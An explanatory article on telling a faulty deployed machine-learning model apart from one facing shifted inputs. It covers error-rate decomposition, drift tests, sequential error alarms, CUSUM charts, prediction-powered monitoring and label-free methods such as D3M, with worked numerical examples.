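# Telling a malfunctioning deployed model from one meeting unusual inputs

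## What may have changed when a deployed model looks wrong

A deployed machine-learning model is one that people rely on for real work, such as a classifier that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis or a large language model that answers customers and writes code. Such models often do worse in use than in testing, and some do well for months and then decline. The operator (whoever runs the model) usually notices a falling score on a dashboard or a run of complaints, and then has to find the cause. Something may have broken, perhaps in a recent update, or the system may be unchanged while users have begun to send requests of a kind it seldom received before. Engineers call breakdowns faults and have studied them for decades, and statisticians study changing inputs under the name dataset shift.

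### The served system

A defect in any part of the *served system*, not only the model, can spoil an answer. The served system is everything between the user's request and the answer: the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the serving software, the hardware, the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before each conversation) and the surrounding program. For a language model, that program is the *harness*, which builds the prompts, runs the model's tools and manages its memory. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, also include document retrieval, input and output filters, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and time. They observe that AI systems tend to degrade silently where ordinary software would crash.

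A deployed model's accuracy can change even when its weights do not. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Pape and colleagues, who held weights, prompts, decoding settings, precision and hardware fixed and changed only the inference engine, the program that loads the model and generates text. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged over 16.60 percentage points across five engines. Some of that came from default settings that an operator could correct, and some from numerical drift that comes with fast serving. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, and found a gap of 9.5 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, or about three of its 30 problems. The gap on a broader composite was 4.8 points. Both studies compared different services at one time, but an operator who changes engine or provider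 could see similar differences with the same weights.

A *fault* is a defect or change in the served system, such as a bad update or a wrong setting, that makes it worse than intended on the same inputs. Anthropic traced a decline in its Claude models in the summer of 2025 to faults in request routing, a server configuration and a compiler, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Such faults may not appear in an error log. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) studied 929 real bugs and found that more than 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as incoherent text, repeated phrases or answers of odd length. A user could easily mistake any of these for a working model failing on an unusual input.

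### Three ways for the error rate to rise

Let fₜ be the served system at time t, x a request and y the right answer to it. Let Pₜ be the distribution of requests and right answers at time t, which is to say how often each pair occurs. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error rate is then the expected loss:

R(t) = E[ℓ(fₜ(x), y)], where x and y come from Pₜ.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) call this quantity the risk in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. A chatbot's reply seldom has one right answer to be compared with, so y stands for whatever a competent grader would need to know to judge the reply.

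Pₜ consists of P(x), how often each request comes in, and P(y|x), which answer is right for a given request. So the error rate can rise because f, P(x) or P(y|x) changed. *Input shift*, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(x), what users ask or show the model, while the served system stays the same. *Changed right answers*, or concept shift, is a change in P(y|x), where the same request now has a different correct output.

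*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a sepsis model whose only input, for simplicity, is the patient's age. Suppose the hospital begins to admit patients much older than those in the training data. The model may do badly on these *out-of-distribution inputs*, which come from a different source than the training data. Or suppose a new microbial strain arrives that is especially severe in children. The children's ages are the same as before, but their risk has gone up, so the model's old prediction is wrong. In a third case, the patients shift slightly towards young adults, who are plentiful in the training data and easier to predict, and the shift does no harm. Because some shifts are harmless, Podkopaev and Ramdas would have the operator state in advance how much error to tolerate. A shift is *benign* if the error rate stays within that tolerance and *harmful*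 if it does not.

More than one of these can happen at once, so it helps to split a rise into parts. Write R(f, p, q) for the error rate of system f on requests with distribution p when the right answers follow q, and mark the earlier period 0 and the later one 1. The total rise, R(f₁, p₁, q₁) − R(f₀, p₀, q₀), is the sum of three differences:

| Part of the rise | Difference |
|---|---|
| Input shift | R(f₀, p₁, q₀) − R(f₀, p₀, q₀) |
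| Changed right answers | R(f₀, p₁, q₁) − R(f₀, p₁, q₀) |
| Changed served system | R(f₁, p₁, q₁) − R(f₀, p₁, q₁) |

Each row changes one ingredient and holds the other two fixed, and the intermediate terms cancel when the rows are added. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the rows for input shift and changes in the right answers to diagnose a fixed model. The bottom row accounts for changes to the system itself.

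The quantity R(f₀, p₁, q₀), the error rate on today's requests under yesterday's right answers, cannot be measured for kinds of request that nobody sent yesterday, because there is no record of the right answers to them. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) avoid this problem by comparing right answers only over inputs that are common in both periods. They then split the effect of input shift into the part due to hard but familiar inputs becoming more frequent and the part due to inputs that were rare or absent in training. In their example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs scores 70% in West Virginia, where it was developed, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia, or people of kinds that were rare there, or people of familiar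 kinds whose chances of having a job are different.

### When the measurement has changed

Operators can only estimate the error rate from scores that a grader gave to a sample of answers, so the grader is a fourth thing that can change. For language models, the grader is often a second language model, called an LLM judge. If the judge becomes stricter, the scores fall even though f, P(x) and P(y|x) are unchanged.

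Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, notes that a vendor can update a judge model without telling anyone, and proposes a way to detect this. The operator keeps a fixed set of human-labeled items and has the current judge re-score them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect those items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels moves, the judge has changed. Li tested the method on two real changes. When one version of Gemini replaced another as the judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset.

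Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, describe how even a fixed judge may come to disagree with human graders because the conversations it scores have changed. Li's fixed items would miss this, since neither the items nor the judge has changed. People would have to grade a fresh sample of recent conversations to find it.

### One total, two causes

Suppose an office assistant handles four types of request. In March its overall accuracy is 0.25 × 95 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.20 × 92 = 86.65%. In April the dashboard shows 84.48%. The table shows two possible sets of April results that would produce that figure.

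| Request type | March accuracy | March share | April share if only the mix changed | April accuracy if only formulas got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 95% | 25% | 22% | 95% |
| Summaries | 90% | 30% | 24% | 90% |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 70% | 25% | 35% | about 61.3% |
| Translations | 92% | 20% | 19% | 92% |
| Overall accuracy | 86.65% | | 84.48% | 84.48% |

In the April where only the mix of requests changed, the system is unchanged and does each type of work as well as before, but people are asking for more of the work it does worst. In the other April, the mix is the same, but the assistant has got worse at formulas. The two cases are easy to tell apart from the accuracy on each type of work, but not from the overall accuracy.

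Banks do a version of this calculation. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) covers credit models that seem to have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad. It reweights the earlier period's customers to match the current mix of products, then recomputes the earlier score. For the assistant, combining March's accuracies with April's shares gives 84.48% if the mix has changed, which explains the whole fall. If the mix is the same, March stays at 86.65% and the whole fall is still unexplained. Wang has tested the method only in simulations, though the arithmetic is not in doubt.

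Accuracy by type can't show why formulas got worse. An update may have broken something, or a new release of the spreadsheet program may have renamed a function, making last month's right answer wrong. The grader may have become stricter about formulas. Or the mix may have changed *within* the type. If the assistant gets 85% of simple formulas right and 40% of nested ones, accuracy falls from 70% to 61.3% when the simple ones fall from two thirds of the total to about 47%. The types have to be narrow enough to reveal such a shift, and the operator may not have chosen the right ones. The opposite mistake is to be reassured by a small change in the average. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Few would worry about that gap, but they note that it could conceal serious harm to one group of patients.

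The drop may also be due to chance. If graders checked 1,000 requests in each month, a fall of 2.17 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in twelve. With 5,000 requests a month, it is about 3.1 standard errors, and chance is no longer a good explanation. Wang's procedure checks for chance first, and looks for causes only if the whole confidence interval for the drop lies beyond the bank's threshold. A *false alarm* is an alarm that goes off when nothing that matters has changed.

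Suppose, finally, that the mix changed and the assistant also got worse at formulas. Accuracy then falls 5.21 points, to 81.44%. The change of mix explains 2.17 of those points. The decline on formulas lowers accuracy by 3.04 points on April's requests, but it would have lowered it by only 2.17 on March's, when fewer people wanted formulas. So the measured size of a fault depends on the traffic used to measure it. Current traffic is usually the better choice, because it comes from the users the fault is hurting.

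### Model limits and latent faults

Some cases don't fit clearly under either a broken system or unusual inputs. A *model limit* is an intact model doing badly on inputs it was never good at. The assistant's 70% on formulas is an example. This limit already existed in March but became noticeable when more people encountered it. The assistant looks broken to someone whose first request for a formula returns nonsense.

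Car makers have separate safety standards for malfunctions and unusual inputs. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes ISO 26262 as covering malfunctions, where a component fails to behave as designed, and ISO 21448 as covering hazards from incomplete requirements and technical limits, which cause harm only under some triggering condition. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) gives the example of direct sunlight blinding a camera. The camera isn't faulty, so replacing it with an identical one wouldn't help.

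A *latent fault* is harder to classify, because it is a real defect in the served system but does no harm until certain inputs trigger it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls such a fault dormant and the input that triggers it the activation pattern. The paper defines a fault as the supposed cause of any error, so a badly trained model would also count. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, that affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

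If a latent fault was present in both periods, then f₀ and f₁ are the same. In the split into three differences, the row for a changed served system is therefore zero, and the entire rise appears in the row for input shift. This correctly describes what changed, but the repair has to be made in the software. A problem is a latent fault rather than a model limit if the same system without the defect would handle the same inputs well. An operator can sometimes find out by running those inputs through an older version. If the older version does better, the newer one has a fault. If it does no better, the question remains open, because the older version may have the same defect. Failure to reproduce the trouble is also weak evidence that there is no fault. Avižienis and colleagues write that most of the faults left in large, complex software depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside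 requests, which makes them very hard to trigger on purpose.

### Why the cause matters

A *rollback* returns the model, or another part of the served system, to an earlier version. If an April update broke the assistant's formulas, a rollback brings them back to 70%. If only the mix of requests changed, the earlier version will score the same 84.48%, and the operator will lose whatever the update improved. Li notes that the opposite mistake, dismissing a real regression as a quirk of the judge, is also serious. A *pause* stops the model's output, or its use for a task, without replacing it. That can limit the harm from any of these causes, but users lose the service in the meantime.

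Two tools are especially useful for finding the cause, and each holds part of the formula fixed. A *probe set* is a fixed collection of inputs that the operator sends repeatedly to check whether the served system has changed. Since x stays the same, new mistakes point to f, provided that the right answers and the grading haven't changed. A *concurrent control* is an older or unchanged version that serves comparable traffic at the same time as the suspect one. Both versions face the same P(x) and P(y|x), so if one grader scores them both, a gap too large for chance must come from the difference between them.

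## Setting alarms on errors instead of on changed inputs

An operator starts to look for a cause only when something, often an automatic alarm, suggests a problem. Inputs are easier to monitor than errors because they arrive with every request, whereas right answers cost money or come late. A bank that predicts whether customers will default within twelve months has to wait a year to find out how accurate its predictions were, but it can compare this month's applicants with last year's straight away. Such comparisons, or *drift tests*, can reveal a change in P(x), but P(x) and the error rate can each change without the other.

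### How drift tests work

Banks mostly use the *population stability index*, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, compare with several alternatives. The analyst sorts customers or requests into groups. If aⱼ is group j's share of the total when the model was built and bⱼ is its share now, the index is

PSI = Σ (bⱼ − aⱼ) × ln(bⱼ / aⱼ), summed over the groups.

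The population stability index is zero when no share has changed, and any change in a share raises it, because the difference between the new and old shares always has the same sign as the logarithm of their ratio. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change.

For the office assistant whose mix of requests changed between March and April, the four terms add up to about 0.05, and two thirds of that comes from formulas. The total is half the usual warning level, although accuracy fell by 2.17 points. In the other April, where only accuracy on formulas fell, the index is exactly zero. If the accountants go on holiday in August, formulas might fall to 5% of requests and short questions rise to 50%, with summaries at 25% and translations still at 20%. The index would then rise to 0.50, even though accuracy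 would improve.

| Month | Stability index against March | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0 | 86.65% |
| April, if only the mix changed | 0.05 | 84.48% |
| April, if only formulas got worse | 0 | 84.48% |
| August | 0.50 | 91.90% |

The customary levels also don't account for sample size. With 1,000 requests and no real change, chance alone would push the index above about 0.008 only one month in twenty, so an index of 0.05 almost certainly reflects a real change. With 100 requests, that threshold is about 0.08, so 0.05 could easily be noise. As du Pisanie and colleagues explain, the threshold falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups.

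The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* takes sample size into account. It suits quantities with a natural order, such as a patient's age or the length of a request. For every value, the analyst calculates the fraction of the old sample and the fraction of the new sample at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions, and the test rejects the idea that nothing has changed if so large a gap would be rare by chance. In a very large sample, however, even a tiny gap would be rare by chance. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank has 100,000 customers, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size is 50.5% men. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which would normally count as strong evidence of a change, but few bankers would care about a change this small.

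Drift tests can also miss real changes when samples are small. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested for drift in chest X-rays using compressed versions of the images combined with a classifier's outputs. When they artificially raised the proportion of male patients, samples of 500 images never produced a p-value below 0.1. With 4,000 images, the test detected the change once the increase reached 40%. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

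### Large shifts without measured harm

The same study includes a large natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19 at a group of three hospitals in Mississauga, Ontario. Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays taken there before and after it arrived, and a classifier that looks for 14 conditions. Their drift test detected the first wave after some delay, but the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the conditions, hardly changed. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it.

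However, the stable average may have hidden changes in individual conditions. When the researchers simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. An operator who cares about a particular group therefore needs a separate error alarm for it, and will have fewer graded cases to base it on.

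Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model at Amsterdam's university hospitals that predicts whether a blood culture will be positive. Between October 2021 and September 2022, the share of its patients admitted to hospital fell outside the normal range, and 328 of the 3,035 visits involved COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. The model's AUROC averaged 0.78, as good as in its original validation, and none of its performance charts gave an alarm. However, a modest decline could have gone unnoticed, because there were only about 250 visits a month, some 34 with a positive culture, and the monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without leaving its control limits.

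Some drift tests also miss harmful shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas examined conformal test martingales, which check whether new examples seem to come from the same source as earlier ones. In one simulation, a shift that was already present when monitoring began lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10%. The tests didn't detect it because all the new data came from the same source. When the inputs drifted slowly, the tests gave similar readings for harmless and harmful drift.

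Drift tests are still useful where grading is expensive. Kore and colleagues recommend using them to decide when to pay for a new set of correct answers.

### Testing the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose to put the alarm on the error rate. It should go off only if the current rate exceeds the original one by more than the operator's tolerance, ε. Since both rates have to be estimated, the test uses a cautious bound for each:

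1. Grade a sample from the original period and compute an upper bound U on the original error rate.
2. As new graded answers come in, keep computing a lower bound Lₜ on the current error rate, where t is the number graded so far.
3. Raise the alarm as soon as Lₜ is greater than U + ε.

Suppose the true error rate has risen by no more than ε. If both bounds are correct, the original rate is at most U, so the current rate is at most U + ε. Lₜ is at most the current rate, so there is no alarm. A false alarm can happen only if at least one bound is wrong. If the operator builds U to have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and Lₜ to have at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

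For the assistant, suppose graders checked 6,000 requests in March and found 801 errors, or 13.35%, and the operator will tolerate a rise of 5 points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, adds √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 6,000)), or 1.75 points. U is then 15.10%, and the alarm goes off when the lower bound passes 20.10%. In April an update breaks the formulas completely, and the error rate jumps to 30.85%. A simple lower bound that holds at all times is

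Lₜ = observed error rate − ln(1/0.025) / (λt) − λ/8,

where λ is a number that the operator fixes in advance. A small λ gives a bound that is loose at first and tight later. With λ = 0.4, and an observed rate that stays at 30.85%, the calculation goes as follows:

| Requests graded since the update | Lower bound on the error rate | Alarm (above 20.10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.4% | No |
| 100 | 16.6% | No |
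| 150 | 19.7% | No |
| 200 | 21.2% | Yes |

The alarm goes off at the 161st graded request. A small decline is much harder to catch. Suppose the operator sets the tolerance at 1 point to detect the 2.17-point fall from the earlier example. The threshold is then 16.10%, and the actual error rate is only 15.52%. The alarm will probably never sound, however many April requests people grade, because the uncertainty about March is too great. With 50,000 graded requests from March and the best choice of λ, detecting the fall would still take about 58,000 from April. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable results possible, and Podkopaev and Ramdas get earlier alarms from bounds that adapt to the variation in the data. For error rates like these, such bounds could roughly halve the numbers of graded requests needed.

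In their experiments, the test raised no alarm for many changes that anyone could see. They trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it digits that they had blurred, moved off-centre or overlaid with zigzag lines. With a tolerance of 10 points, only the off-centre digits consistently set off the alarm, although they arguably look the least altered. In a test on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently set it off.

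### Why repeated looks matter

Many dashboards run an ordinary significance test every day. At the 5% level, such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was chosen beforehand. Over thirty independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%.

If each day's test uses all the data collected so far, the results are not independent, and false alarms accumulate more slowly but still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a textbook lower bound that should fail 10% of the time, recomputing it as the sample grew to 1,000. The share of runs in which the bound had failed at least once soon passed 10%.

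One remedy is to divide the 5% among the looks. With thirty looks, each would get 0.17%. If monitoring has no planned end, the shares have to keep shrinking, and under one common scheme the thirtieth look gets only 0.003%. Dividing the 5% this way controls false alarms but slows the response to real trouble, partly because it doesn't account for how much successive looks overlap.

A better bound is one that stays valid however often the operator checks it. One such bound comes from imagining a gambler who bets that the assistant's error rate is above 20%. The gambler starts with one dollar, which is multiplied by 1.8 after each wrong answer and by 0.8 after each right one. If the error rate is exactly 20%, the game is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a player of a fair or losing game who can't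 go into debt has at most a 1 in 40 chance of *ever* turning one dollar into forty. So if the gambler reaches forty dollars, the operator can reject every error rate up to 20%, with at most a 2.5% risk of being wrong. At an error rate of 30.85%, this would typically take about 140 graded requests.

Podkopaev and Ramdas build their tightest bounds from bets of this kind, with stakes that depend on the results so far. These bounds assume that the error rate is constant during monitoring. For a rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, on the average error rate to date. They also assume that the graded examples are independent. This assumption needs some care with language models because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, as Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*. The operator learns less from ten requests in one conversation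 than from ten requests by different users.

### CUSUM and the time between false alarms

Averaging errors over the whole monitoring period delays the alarm when trouble starts late. Suppose the assistant has answered 1,000 graded requests at its usual 13.35% error rate when the formulas break and the rate jumps to 30.85%. The average since monitoring began will not exceed the 5-point tolerance until people have graded another 400 requests. If the assistant had answered 10,000 requests at the usual error rate before the break, it would take another 4,000.

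An operator can avoid this by starting a new test at every request and raising the alarm as soon as any test does. There is then no limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm, but Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classical result that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ graded requests, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 requests. Guaranteeing an average of 10,000 would require a δ of 0.01%.

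Factories have long used a simpler method, the cumulative sum chart or *CUSUM*. To detect a fall in daily accuracy xᵢ from its normal level μ, the operator computes

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + μ − K − xᵢ)

and raises an alarm when Sᵢ exceeds a threshold H. Each day adds the shortfall in accuracy, less an allowance K for ordinary variation. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long run of good days doesn't offset a later decline. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, express both settings in standard deviations of the daily score, with K = kσ and H = hσ. A typical choice is k = 0.5, which suits a fall of one standard deviation, and h = 4.

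With 100 graded requests a day, the assistant's daily accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so K is 1.7 points and H is 13.6 points. By a standard approximation, this chart would take about 17 days to detect the 2.17-point fall and would give a false alarm about once every 340 days. If the operator lowers K to half the expected fall, detection takes about 11 days, but false alarms come about every 110 days. Either setting needs fewer than 2,000 graded requests to detect the fall, while the sequential test needs tens of thousands. The chart is much quicker because it treats March's accuracy as exactly known, doesn't require the fall to exceed a tolerance, and limits only how often false alarms occur.

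Prathapan and colleagues, a group led from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), measured this trade-off in simulations where a score with a standard deviation of 0.05 fell from 0.86 to 0.83:

| h | k | Average delay in days | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 404 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37.2 | 1,251 |
| 4 | 1 | 184 | 8,197 |
| 5 | 1 | 424 | 62,519 |

All four settings are conservative for such a small drop. Even at k = 0.6, the allowance equals the drop of 0.03, so after the change the sum rises only by chance. A k of 0.3 would have followed the paper's rule of thumb.

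They also tried the chart on a model that looks for cancer in mammograms. Halfway through, they applied a filter that removes noise from the images, as a clinic might. With k = 0.5, the chart took three to four days to detect the resulting rise in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears, from 83.7% to 87.6%. The data contained too few cancers to monitor the share that the model caught, so the chart could not show whether the filter had made the model miss more of them. In a later study, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) report that a change of 1.5 standard deviations took five days to detect on average, with 293 days between false alarms. Prathapan has also presented an FDA tool, AIM-CU, that works out the settings from the false-alarm rate an operator will accept.

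CUSUM estimates μ and σ from an initial period in which the system must be known to be working. If the system was already faulty during that period, the chart will treat the fault as normal.

### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

These methods all need a steady supply of graded answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement a small number of true labels with many that a second model predicts. At each step they estimate the error rate as

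The estimated error rate is (true error rate on the labeled sample) + η × (predicted error rate on the unlabeled sample − predicted error rate on the labeled sample).

Suppose people check 100 of the assistant's answers and find 16% wrong. An LLM judge marks 22% of the same answers as wrong, and 20% of another 1,500 that people haven't checked. The judge's figures suggest that the 100 were slightly harder than usual, so with η = 1 the estimate becomes 16 + (20 − 22) = 14%.

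This estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, because the judge's error rates on the two samples have the same expected value and cancel. This holds even if the judge becomes stricter mid-month, provided that the same judge scores both samples. However, people have to grade a random sample of the traffic, rather than answers that users complained about.

The weight η determines how much the judge's verdicts count. Zhang and colleagues calculate it from recent data as the covariance between true and predicted errors, divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of the predicted errors, where n and N are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled examples. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, the weight is near zero. The alarm rule is Podkopaev and Ramdas's, with the new estimates replacing the old ones.

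In the experiments, each step brought one true label and 15 predicted ones. The first monitored model was an image classifier that received steadily noisier pictures. Its average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version with true labels alone did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels during monitoring raised no alarm. The other main test used a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

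For the language model, 15 machine-made labels per step saved about 30 human ones out of 530. A better labeler helped more. The alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1, and at step 509 with the weakest labeler, a Qwen model with three billion parameters. With η fixed at 1, the alarm with that weak labeler came at step 528, barely earlier than with no labeler. In other tests, an inaccurate labeler with a fixed weight made detection slower. All these alarms would have come later under a stricter limit on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, five times the figure in the assistant example.

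### An error alarm does not name the cause

The assistant gets 15.52% of its answers wrong in both versions of April, so an alarm based only on whether each answer was right can't distinguish the two versions, however many answers people grade.

Xie suggests that an alarm on a language model might lead to recalibration, a fallback, an audit, human review or the suspension of one feature. Choosing among these requires a diagnosis. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, finding the root cause in a hospital requires the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians to work together. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* treats detecting changed inputs, monitoring the quality of outputs and understanding the causes of variation as separate aims.

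An operator can narrow down the cause of an alarm somewhat by adjusting the chart for the mix of cases. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* does this for medical scans. A statistical model predicts how likely the AI is to report a finding from facts such as the patient's age and sex, and a CUSUM adds up the departures from that prediction. For the assistant, the operator could compare each answer with March's accuracy on the same type of request. That chart would stay flat in the April where only the mix changed and rise in the April where formulas got worse. But like the accuracy figures for each type, it would not show why the formulas got worse.

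## Monitoring when the right answers are missing or late

Some operators don't learn the right answers in time for an error alarm to be useful. Until the answers arrive, they have only the new inputs, the model's outputs and some older cases with known answers. Some methods use these to estimate how much the model's performance has dropped across a batch of inputs, and others score each input by how unusual it looks. All of them need an assumption about what has changed, because the same unlabeled data can fit several error rates.

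### What unlabeled data can't show

Suppose there are two versions of April. In one, a renamed spreadsheet function makes some of the office assistant's formulas wrong, and in the other, nothing changes. Users send the same requests and get the same replies in both. A monitor that uses no labels therefore receives identical data and is equally likely to raise an alarm in either version. If the operator has limited false alarms to 5%, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of detecting the harm.

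*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that collecting more unlabeled inputs improves the estimate of the input distribution, P(x), but can't reveal which rule for the right answers produced the data. Guarantees require an assumption that links the old data to the new, such as that each input still has the same right answer.

The choice of assumption matters even when the inputs have plainly changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that any method that estimates error correctly under input shift will be wrong under *label shift*, and vice versa. In label shift, some right answers become more common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before.

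For example, a hospital might use a crude model that declares a patient infected whenever the patient has a fever. Fever was present in 400 of 1,000 past patients and is present in 600 of 1,000 recent ones. The hospital doesn't yet know which recent patients are infected.

| | Past patients | Recent, if a fever means what it did | Recent, if infection has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, infected | 240 | 360 | 520 |
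| Fever, not infected | 160 | 240 | 80 |
| No fever, infected | 60 | 40 | 130 |
| No fever, not infected | 540 | 360 | 270 |
| Model's accuracy | 78% | 72% | 79% |

Under input shift, 60% of feverish patients are infected, as in the past. Under label shift, 80% of infected patients have a fever, as in the past. Both columns fit everything the hospital knows, yet accuracy has dropped by six points in one and risen by one point in the other. A small random sample of test results would soon show which column is right, and the method of Zhang and colleagues gets more information from such a sample.

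### A broken pipeline that looks like a change in customers

The shift can also come from a fault in the served system, which includes the programs that assemble the model's inputs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, study a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will cancel. If users really listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them will leave. If a database join fails to match some users' listening records to their accounts, the pipeline fills in zeros. Recorded activity falls in the same way, but nobody is more likely to leave.

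The researchers simulated both problems and tested two standard ways to estimate the model's current F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are right. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones. It assumes that the same recorded activity still implies the same risk of leaving. *Optimal transport* matches each current record with a past one and uses the past outcome for the current record. It assumes that only the records have changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

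| What had changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was true. When both problems occurred together, the operator would have done better to assume nothing had happened.

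Leest and colleagues propose looking for the cause in the pipeline. If the pipeline records whether each join found a match and how old each table is, the operator can reproduce the failure on past customers with known outcomes, then reweight those customers to match the current population. The operator can then estimate current performance and how much of the loss a repair would recover. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. The method works only for the parts of the pipeline that keep such records.

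### D3M: disagreement between models that fit equally well

Two models can fit the same training data equally well and still give different predictions for a patient unlike any in it. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this to build a monitor for classifiers called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). It needs no labels after deployment, and no access to the training data, which privacy rules may forbid the operator to keep. It works as follows:

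1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The deployed model's prediction comes from the average over that range.
2. Take a batch of m normal inputs from outside the training set. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the plausible range, and find the one that differs most from the deployed model's predictions. Record the share of inputs on which it differs, φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢₖ ≠ ȳᵢ], where ȳᵢ is the deployed model's prediction for input i and ŷᵢₖ is that of alternative k.
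3. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to find out how large φ normally gets.
4. After deployment, calculate φ for each new batch of m inputs. Raise an alarm if it reaches the 1 − α quantile of the normal values, where α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept.

If α is 10% and φ is below 12 out of 50 for 90% of normal batches, a new batch with a φ of 20 out of 50 sets off the alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to make models perform worse. They trained a heart-disease model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then applied it to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. They gave a CIFAR-10 image classifier new photographs that other researchers had collected to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. They also applied a model for detecting cancer in lymph-node slides to slides from a new hospital. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

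| Inputs in the batch | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Lymph-node slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Small batches gave erratic results. On the heart disease data, with batches of 50 patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across repeated training runs. Detectron, an older method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring, had detection rates of 82%, 83% and 96% on the three shifts with batches of 50.

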